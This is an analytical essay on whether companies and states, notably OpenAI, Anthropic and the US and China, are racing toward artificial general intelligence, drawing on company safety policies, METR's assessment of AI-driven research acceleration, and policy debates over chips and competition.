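# The claim that a race toward artificial general intelligence has begun, and its effects on funding, secrecy and competition

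## What it means to say that a race toward AGI has begun

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds capable humans across nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all of that work. Since the early 2010s, researchers, company founders and government officials have said that companies or states are competing, or soon will be, to build one or the other first. They have used this claim to ask for money, argue against regulation and warn about safety.

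"Race" is a narrower term than "competition", since supermarkets can compete for decades without any of them winning. Calling something a race implies that it has an end point, that finishing first brings something that finishing second does not, and that the competitors set their pace mainly by each other. People disagree about whether each of these three things is true of AGI development.

### Where the finish line is

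The term AGI has never had a settled meaning. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, computer scientists adopted it in the late 1990s and early 2000s because some of them felt that the field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. They wanted to return to the older goal of a broadly capable machine, one that could also do physical work. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in the article that robots went on struggling with laundry and doorknobs, and common definitions dropped the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection, so the definition in effect shifted toward tasks that software already did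 fairly well.

Current definitions of AGI still set different thresholds. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in its Charter that AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition while failing at much paid work and at everything nobody pays for. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), sets a much higher bar. It requires a system to be at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive capacity and every domain, and able to pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed six levels in 2023, from "No AI" to "Superhuman". They placed ChatGPT and Google's Gemini at the level called "emerging AGI", which requires only the ability of an unskilled human, or slightly more, across a wide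 range of nonphysical tasks. They did not specify which tasks to use, or how many.

Several companies met the lowest of these standards years ago, and the race continued. The highest could be met well after AI has transformed the economy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time", which would leave a race toward it without a clear finish. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan" and doubts that general intelligence exists in people or machines.

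Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum avoid the problem by defining the finish line in terms of the prize. On their account, the competitors want a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who meant an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". The race ends when an AI first provides that advantage, and it matters less whether anyone calls that AI AGI. They point out that countries do not run a GDP race, because no level of output ends the contest. And if powerful AI brought large benefits without domination, the losers could catch up in time and would have much less to fear from coming second.

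Writers often conflate AGI with superintelligence when they describe the race and its prize. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays on the coming decade reportedly found readers in US policy circles, wrote that "superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage", but two sentences later he was writing about "the race to AGI". *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026), a Euronews article, merges the two terms into "artificial general superintelligence (AGI)". This matters little if AGI and superintelligence arrive close together, but if years separate them, a country could reach AGI first without gaining a decisive advantage.

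There may also be no single level of capability that decides the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI capability as a series of numbered levels. Progress may be smooth enough that dominance takes a wide gap, such as level 30 against a rival's level 15. The winner would then be whoever gets far enough ahead, at whatever level, and a small lead at the moment of "AGI" might be worth very little. People who favour a race seem to assume instead that some level N lets its owner dominate anyone at the level just below.

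### A test for racing

That leaves the runners. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, an actor races to AGI if its decisions about frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) come mainly from the goal of speeding up so as to get to AGI before others do. Two priorities follow from this. The racer avoids rules and promises that would slow its own work, and it tries to slow the work of its competitors. Together with the finish line and the prize, the definition gives three questions to ask about any company or government:

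1. Is it trying to reach AGI, or some other identifiable level of AI, rather than to keep improving what it sells or uses?
2. Does it believe that getting there first brings a lasting benefit that getting there second would not?
3. Does that belief mainly explain how it develops AI, so that without a rival close by it would go slower, publish more or take more care?

The second question is broader than the two philosophers would make it, because they count only a contest for a decisive strategic advantage as a race. That definition fits governments, but a company might want to be first for a smaller prize, such as a market that later arrivals cannot win back. It would be odd to rule this out by definition before looking at how companies behave.

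The third question is the hardest, because ordinary commerce produces much of the same behaviour. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) admitted that it looks weird for OpenAI to be "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", and attributed the spending to a belief in universal prosperity. Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models. The purchases alone don't show whether a company is racing to AGI, expects a very large market, or means exactly what Altman wrote, because it would buy the compute in all three cases.

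Better evidence comes from choices where the motives conflict, such as giving a model away or holding back a release. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use such evidence to argue that no race to AGI was under way in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in cutting-edge systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and between countries, and many frontier models were open-weight, so anyone could download and run them. A government that feared domination by whoever reached AGI first would probably have tried to stop most of this. Funding and openness can both change quickly, however, so the conclusion for 2025 can't be assumed to hold in later years.

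The test also needs a separate answer for each side. One actor can race while its supposed rival is doing something else entirely.

### Companies, states and the advice to race

People who say "the AI race" may mean a contest between companies or one between states, and the stakes differ. Governments can tax companies, license them or shut them down, so a company that reached AGI first would still need its government's permission to use it. States have no such authority above them. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it, the argument for a race between states is that AGI would automate most labour, which would greatly speed up economic and technological progress and so lead to military superiority. China's government announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, but that is not the same as planning to reach AGI first.

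Speakers freely mix the race between companies with the race between states. OpenAI, whose nearest competitors are American, argued to the US government that restrictions on using copyrighted material would hurt the country's chances in the race against China. The argument may well be right, but it would also suit a company that was mainly worried about its domestic rivals. Evidence that companies are racing does not show that states are, or vice versa.

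Saying that a race exists is different again from advising someone to run in it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the advice:

- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- Controlling it while competitors do not would give a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Some other actor is racing already, or probably will.

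Only the last of these is the race claim. Someone can believe that China is racing and still think that joining in would be a mistake, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves hold that racing is in nobody's interest. The advice to race has a selfish version, in which a nation should race for its own good, and a moral version, in which the world is better off if, say, a liberal democracy wins. The moral version also requires an assumption about how that democracy would behave with nobody left to check it. Political speeches tend to mix the two versions.

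### Where the claim came from

In 2011 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with an open-source AGI project called OpenCog, coined the term "AGI Sputnik moment" in an interview. *AGI Sputnik Moment*, an entry by Alex_Altair, pedrochaves and habryka in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, explains the analogy. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed the public that space technology worked, and it set off the space race, with long-term funding from the American and Soviet governments. Goertzel imagined a demonstration impressive enough to convince people outside the field that AGI was feasible too. The resulting investment would not have to come from governments. Goertzel thought that if the moment came soon, this investment would put AGI built through computer science ahead of other approaches, such as simulating a brain.

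Goertzel also wanted a demonstration of this kind as a way to get funding for OpenCog, so he hoped to receive some of the money he forecast. That is a reason to look for other evidence, though not to think the forecast wrong.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, defined the moment as an achievement that makes useful, human-level AGI in the short to medium term "broadly evident to the public and policy makers". They argued that a ban after this would come too late. Some nations might prohibit the work, but others would continue it for the benefits, and the technology would advance faster than diplomacy. They compared AGI with nuclear weapons, which governments have only partly managed to restrain, even though other countries can detect the large physical effects of nuclear tests from a distance. A country that cheated on an AGI ban would be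 much harder to catch. They thought a failed ban might be worse than none, since it would shift the work from cooperative countries to rogue ones. They allowed that there might be time to set up treaties if progress hit a severe technical bottleneck after that point.

They thought a ban before the moment was no more feasible. Ordinary AI was already useful in search engines, trading systems and military logistics, and they saw no way to write a rule that separated it from early AGI. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to devise tests for general intelligence and had reached no definitive conclusion. They also wrote that if one nation slowed down, "the odds seem very high" that others would deliberately speed up to take advantage.

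It is hard to decide what counts as AGI, and the disagreement over definitions since then supports this point. The last step of the argument is weaker. Goertzel and Pitt assumed that states would respond to a rival's restraint by accelerating, which is roughly what the race claim asserts, but they gave no case in which a state had done so. They did mention a case of successful restraint, in which government policy had slowed nuclear power research, but set it aside because the economic benefit was modest and the risks were immediate. They advised developing advanced AGI sooner rather than later, before there was so much technical infrastructure that people with less concern for ethics could rush ahead.

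Three years later, Altman made much the same argument in private and named a rival. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator (YC), emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the records of Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. Altman had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The project would try to recruit many of the top fifty or so people in the field and give them startup-like pay if it worked, while some kind of nonprofit held the technology for the world. It would also "aggressively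 support all regulation". Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation", and OpenAI launched that December.

By the test above, these emails come close to a plan to race. The goal, as Altman put it the following month, was "to create the first general AI". Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's other founders, described the prize in a September 2017 message to Musk and Altman. They wrote that OpenAI existed partly to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one. They had also come to worry that the company structure then under negotiation offered Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Altman's stated motive for starting at all was the existence of a rival.

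The founders wrote all this privately, years before a court case made it public, so it is better evidence of what they wanted than a press release would be. But Altman was seeking a rich backer's support at the time, and a plan for a laboratory is limited evidence of how the laboratory later behaved.

In public, OpenAI treated the race as a future danger. Its Charter, which Desmarais dates to 2018, warned that the last stretch of work on AGI could become "a competitive race" that left too little time to make the technology safe. OpenAI therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI later described this in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as helping other organisations "instead of racing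 with them".

The promise was loosely worded from the start. It did not specify who would judge whether another project was value-aligned or how close it was to AGI, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough. It had therefore committed itself both to leading and to standing aside for a suitable leader, and could largely decide for itself which commitment applied.

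Altman's principles of April 2026 contain no warning about a race, and Desmarais noticed that they also omit the promise to stand aside. Instead, Altman wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. In a blog post the same month, which Desmarais quotes, Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things". He wrote that the only solution was to share the technology widely so that no one has the ring.

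### Later claims

Most race claims after the Charter have concerned states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite all of those below except the last.

- **June 2023:** The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published an essay that called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI.
- **June 2024:** Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake in the race to AGI.
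- **October 2024:** Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that democracies need to build powerful AI before authoritarian states do, a view Altman shares.
- **November 2024:** A US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.
- **April 2025:** The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published a scenario that predicted a race between the US and China without endorsing one.
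- **July 2025:** The US government put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan.
- **2025:** The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found no support in China's public rhetoric or known investment for the view that it was racing to AGI.
- **April 2026:** Altman warned that "a small handful of companies" could end up controlling superintelligence.

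## Whether AI companies are racing one another

Several leading AI companies say they want to build AGI. To count as racing, they must also believe that getting there first brings a lasting advantage, and that belief must make them move faster or take less care than they would without a close rival. The evidence suggests, with some qualification, that OpenAI and Anthropic are racing, since both have written that they may relax their own safety requirements if competitors are less careful. It is less clear that reaching AGI first is either company's main motive, because firms in ordinary markets also cut corners when their rivals do.

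A company that mainly wants to reach AGI first would sometimes keep its best model for its own researchers and give them compute that paying customers wanted, whereas a company that mainly wants customers will sell that model as soon as it can. How a company divides its compute would therefore be good evidence of its aim, but outsiders rarely see it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, planned in 2026 to check how Anthropic split its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news site's summary of METR's findings, Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

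### From many projects to a few companies

In 2017 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, counted 45 projects trying to build AGI. Baum used papers, websites and other public information, and recorded each project's institution, country, size, stated goals and work on safety. McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 projects in 37 countries.

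These counts show how many groups had AGI as a goal, but little about whether they were racing. A small university team and DeepMind each counted as one project, and the search would have missed a secret project. Most of the projects in the 2017 survey also published their code, which a group trying to finish first would be unlikely to do.

The field has since narrowed, because very few organisations can pay for the data centres that train a frontier model. The newsletter Understanding AI picked out six models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, to show how AI's ability to complete software tasks grew between GPT-3.5 and February 2026. Google is also in the leading group, and a few more companies are trying to join it. With so few competitors, each can watch the others closely and match their pace, which was hardly possible among 72 scattered projects. Having few competitors also makes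 it easier to agree on restraint, so concentration alone doesn't determine whether the companies will race or hold back.

### Releases, staff and testing time

The lead can change hands quickly. METR measures how long a human programmer would need for the software tasks that a model can complete. According to Understanding AI, GPT-4 could complete four-minute tasks in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 forty-minute tasks in December 2024, and GPT-5 three-hour tasks in August 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which reached twelve hours, twice the previous leader's time. That leader was an OpenAI model released two months earlier. Anthropic's own releases have also come close together. Its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, came about six weeks after that for Claude Opus 5.5.

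The shrinking gaps between the six models are weak evidence of a race to AGI. Customers can switch models easily, so a company that fell behind for half a year could lose much of its business even if nobody believed in AGI. The gaps also partly reflect which models the newsletter covered.

Pay has the same weakness as evidence. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a paper on competition law, cites a Bloomberg report that Meta hired Ruoming Pang away from Apple with a package worth more than $200 million. Meta must have expected one person's work to be worth a great deal, but banks and football clubs expect the same of their stars, and we can't tell from the figure alone whether Meta was paying for AGI or for better products. The competition for staff also extends to the people who check the companies. During METR's work at Anthropic, one member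 of the METR team discussed a job there, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

Testing time is more direct evidence of whether companies are racing, because a company that tests less gives up some care for speed. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days with its newer models, compared with months in the past. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may be true, and if it is, the number of days is a poor measure of care.

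Some tests can't be hurried, however. Anthropic (2026), explaining a rewrite of its safety policy, described an extensive laboratory trial it had supported to find out whether its models added to biological risks. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how its staff used the model and had counted one missing response as a "no". METR was persuaded partly by evidence that appeared only after the release, including its own evaluations. Some of the evidence about models' safety therefore now arrives after their release, as would happen in any fast-moving market,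 whatever the companies' motives.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The companies' written policies are better evidence, because in them the companies state how a rival's conduct would affect their own.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out what safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's. These conditions are fairly demanding, although OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them.

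In a footnote to the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold for dangerous capabilities, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that its own model would then add little to the existing risk. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the danger openly and press the US government for regulation.

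The larger change at Anthropic came in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the original 2023 policy, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

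The industry recommendations and Anthropic's own plan differ most for AI that can automate research. The recommendations call for a strong argument that nobody, even a team backed by a leading state, can steal or misuse a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security research, log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish the results. Completing this plan would not guarantee that a company could make the recommended argument.

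Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused for safety while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was preparing for what rivals might do.

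In its February explanation, Anthropic cited competitors, but also tests that could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a political climate hostile to regulation. Some of the strongest protections were out of reach for any single company. The think tank RAND had described security that would stop the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible", which would have been an obstacle even for a company with no competitors.

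Even so, Anthropic wrote plainly that it promises less on its own than it thinks safety requires, in large part because of what other developers do. That largely meets the test's requirement that a racer would take more care without a rival. It doesn't show that Anthropic wants to win for the sake of winning. A company that sincerely feared a less careful company taking the lead would have written the same policy as one that simply disliked binding commitments, so we can't infer Anthropic's motive from the text.

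Anthropic also made some commitments that go the other way. It undertook to stay in line with the industry recommendations in situations where it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing so too. This is interesting because of the game that people usually use to describe the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lay out the case for racing in this form, with illustrative payoffs of which only the order matters:

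| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A company with these preferences would race even if it knew its rival would hold back, because it values racing alone (4) above holding back together (3). Anthropic's conditional promise implies the opposite preference. If the other companies share that preference, they are racing only because they doubt each other, and reliable inspection might be enough to remove that doubt. But the promise requires little of Anthropic until the condition is met, so it is only modest evidence of what the company would do.

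### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) gave outsiders an unusually close look at the pace inside one of these companies. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, compute, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

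The public part of the case rests largely on an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. To explain the drop, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

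The result also depends on unreleased models. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on released models alone, one could still argue that the pace changed only once, with a jump at the first Mythos model. That argument is hard to defend when Anthropic's internal models are included.

METR guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though they saw "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that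 would stop the acceleration over the next year.

These findings are limited because benchmarks with clear answers may be a poor guide to messier work, and Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on many of them. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take some of the conclusions on trust. I put more weight on the direction of the change than on the figure of two.

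Anthropic's policy has its own threshold for this kind of speed-up, which can be met in either of two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. For the second, the company must "observe or expect" AI progress at double the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. If compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 9 times, and a year at double the rate would bring a gain of 81 times.

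Anthropic's account of where it stood changed quickly. In its August risk report, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though METR agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Nicholas Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, tracked the wording in the documents that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On 2 November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met it, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A few days earlier, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at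 METR but took no part in the assessment, had written that she thought from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

A company with no rivals would also like its researchers to get more done, so a faster pace is not in itself a sign of racing. But it can make a lead more valuable. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another, and AI then doubles the leader's pace while the other's stays the same. A year later the gap is eighteen months of work at the old pace. If AI speeds up both companies equally, the gap stays at six months of work. METR studied only Anthropic, so its estimate does not show whether AI is speeding up some companies more than others.

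Anthropic seems to think that a great deal depends on coming first. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Companies use a prospectus to list everything that could go wrong, so some exaggeration is likely. Even so, Anthropic comes close to saying that coming second would do lasting harm, and this is the best evidence that it meets that part of the test. However, the loss would be commercial, which falls well short of the domination that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have in mind.

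### Evidence against a race

The companies earn a lot of money from models that are useful now. Benjamin Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7 times in 2025. A business growing that fast has a strong reason to build better models quickly, whether or not it cares about AGI. Sales also pay for research, so the pursuit of revenue and the pursuit of AGI can support each other.

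The companies also cooperate on safety. Felstead describes the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members have agreed to share safety information and have a fund for outside safety research. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that their developers did not intend. The public knows few details of the information-sharing, and safety findings are probably among the less damaging things to share with a competitor. Still, companies in an all-out race would be unlikely to cooperate even this much.

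Delayed releases are hard to interpret as evidence of whether companies are racing. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for about nine months, citing the danger of misuse. Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic says it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The delay was real restraint and probably lost Anthropic customers, but its rivals' progress influenced when it ended.

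OpenAI gained little by keeping GPT-2 to itself in 2019. But once AI can do a good part of AI research, a company that withholds its strongest model may be giving its own researchers a tool that competitors lack, even if it may also be protecting the public. One would need to know whether the company also restricted its own use of the model before counting the delay as evidence against racing.

A pause in development would be clearer evidence, because a company that paused would give up the internal benefit too. Felstead lists an agreement to pause when models cross certain safety thresholds as one way laboratories could cooperate. American competition law makes this risky, since rivals who agree to restrict their output can look like a cartel. Anthropic has asked regulators what safety coordination the law permits. Companies that would all prefer to slow down together might therefore keep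 going, partly on legal advice, and from outside this would look much like a race.

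## Whether the United States and China are racing toward AGI

Neither the American nor the Chinese government was clearly racing to AGI in late 2026, judged by the same three questions. They compete hard over AI chips, exports and weapons, and several leading Chinese laboratories want to build AGI. But the Chinese government mostly plans to spread AI through the economy, while American officials have disagreed about whether AGI is close enough to plan for. The case that the two countries are racing is nevertheless stronger than it was in 2025, because the best Chinese models have come within months of the best American ones and Chinese laboratories now talk openly about AI that improves itself.

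### The case for staying ahead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) compares two futures. In the first, the United States tightens its controls on advanced chips, and its laboratories lead China's by 12 to 24 months in 2028. In the second, the United States leaves the gaps in those controls open, and Chinese laboratories catch up or nearly catch up.

Anthropic thinks the difference would matter for repression and war. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish the rest, and AI could do that work instead. Armies could deploy a new capability within weeks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them by itself. Anthropic reasons that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

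Anthropic argues that an advantage in chips would grow into a lasting lead in AI. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and models that help build their successors speed up the whole process. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

If so, coming first brings a lasting benefit, which meets the condition in the second question. But Anthropic is wary of the word "race" because it can suggest "a finish line, after which one side will conclusively secure victory". The company expects a continuing contest over who builds the best models, who uses them most widely, whose technology the rest of the world buys, and which countries stay politically stable.

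The paper is better evidence of why an American company wants its country ahead than of what China wants. Anthropic writes that the Party is eager to make China the leading AI power and that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, but a government that wanted a strong AI industry without pursuing AGI would do the same. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies that tighter controls would hold back, which is a reason to check its facts but not to dismiss them.

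### What Washington has done

American policy came closest to racing under President Biden. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article critical of the race claim, describes three ideas that spread through policy circles after ChatGPT came out: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Officials tried to keep China from reaching AGI first by limiting its supply of chips, which fits the definition of racing because racers try to slow their competitors. But the government announced its sweeping chip controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so the alarm that followed can't explain why the controls began.

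Several of President Trump's advisers rejected the premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, took winning to mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a contest for market share. A country can pursue that goal by selling chips to its rival, and in December 2025 Trump announced that the government would license exports of Nvidia's advanced H200 chip to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts", according to Brookings. The decision is much harder to defend if chips will soon determine who gets AGI.

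The US government then began to restrain its own companies. *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 article in the ChinaTalk newsletter, describes the system the government set up after Mythos as an involuntary licensing regime for frontier models. A government whose main aim was to reach AGI first would avoid such rules, although a company that has to delay a release can still use the model for its own research.

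American strategy still looked unsettled in September. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarised a paper in which the think tank RAND advised the government to keep its options open on the way to superintelligence, because nobody knows how the next phase will go. RAND wanted the government to fund both technology to verify possible agreements and national security agencies that can exploit AI. RAND's advice is not government policy, but it would be of little use to a government already committed to a race.

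### How far behind the Chinese models are

The lag between two countries' models usually means the time since the leader first reached the follower's present level. In May, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" and stressed that such estimates are uncertain. According to ChinaTalk, Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese laboratory Zhipu, predicted a month later that China would match Anthropic's Mythos model before the end of the year. That would be about eight months after Anthropic first gave the model to its partners.

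Rankings also place Chinese models near the front, although they don't show how many months behind those models are. Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026), an essay on AI's development and governance, reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot, came fourth of 189 models in tests by Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Zhou concludes that the gap is still narrowing.

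The ranking of models depends on the skill tested. Zhou also reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one cybersecurity test, but a model can lead on one test and still be well behind overall.

The gap is hard to measure, partly because outside testers mostly see only the models that companies release. METR's work at Anthropic showed how much an assessment can change when it includes a company's internal models. A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the leader is moving. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is six months of work behind. If both sides double their pace, the leader covers the same distance in three months, so the measured lag halves even though the gap in capability is unchanged. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, so this effect may explain some of the apparent catching up.

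Anthropic says the Chinese companies stay close behind through talent, but also through smuggled chips, data centres rented abroad, and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). To the extent that they rely on distillation, they can follow closely but would struggle to overtake, because they need somebody else's better model to learn from.

If the lag is only months, neither country can assume it would be the only one to reach AGI. But the lag is not evidence of whether the Chinese government wants AGI, since private companies built these models and had commercial reasons to do so.

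### What Chinese companies want

Executives at DeepSeek, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and Alibaba have all named AGI as a goal. The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race* (2025) reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, made AGI the company's mission and thought it might be only two years away. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI "a certainty" and artificial superintelligence "the ultimate goal", according to the Jamestown Foundation (2025).

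Such talk can also be good for business. In an introduction to Afra's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, ChinaTalk's editor thought Wu was sincere but that the stock market explained more of Alibaba's change of tone. The shares had jumped when the company reported growth in its cloud business and repeated its plan to spend $50 billion on AI over three years. The term has also become a general selling point. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai whose owners joke that it is "all about bubbles".

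The Chinese companies spend far less than their American competitors. Transformer reports that Zhipu raised about $2 billion in total from its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to create AGI, while Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines.

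This difference is weak evidence about what the companies want, though people often cite it as proof that China isn't racing. A company that badly wanted AGI but couldn't buy enough chips would also spend less, work on efficiency and look for another route. Chan himself attributes the pattern partly to constraints on the industry. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scaling up compute when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital.

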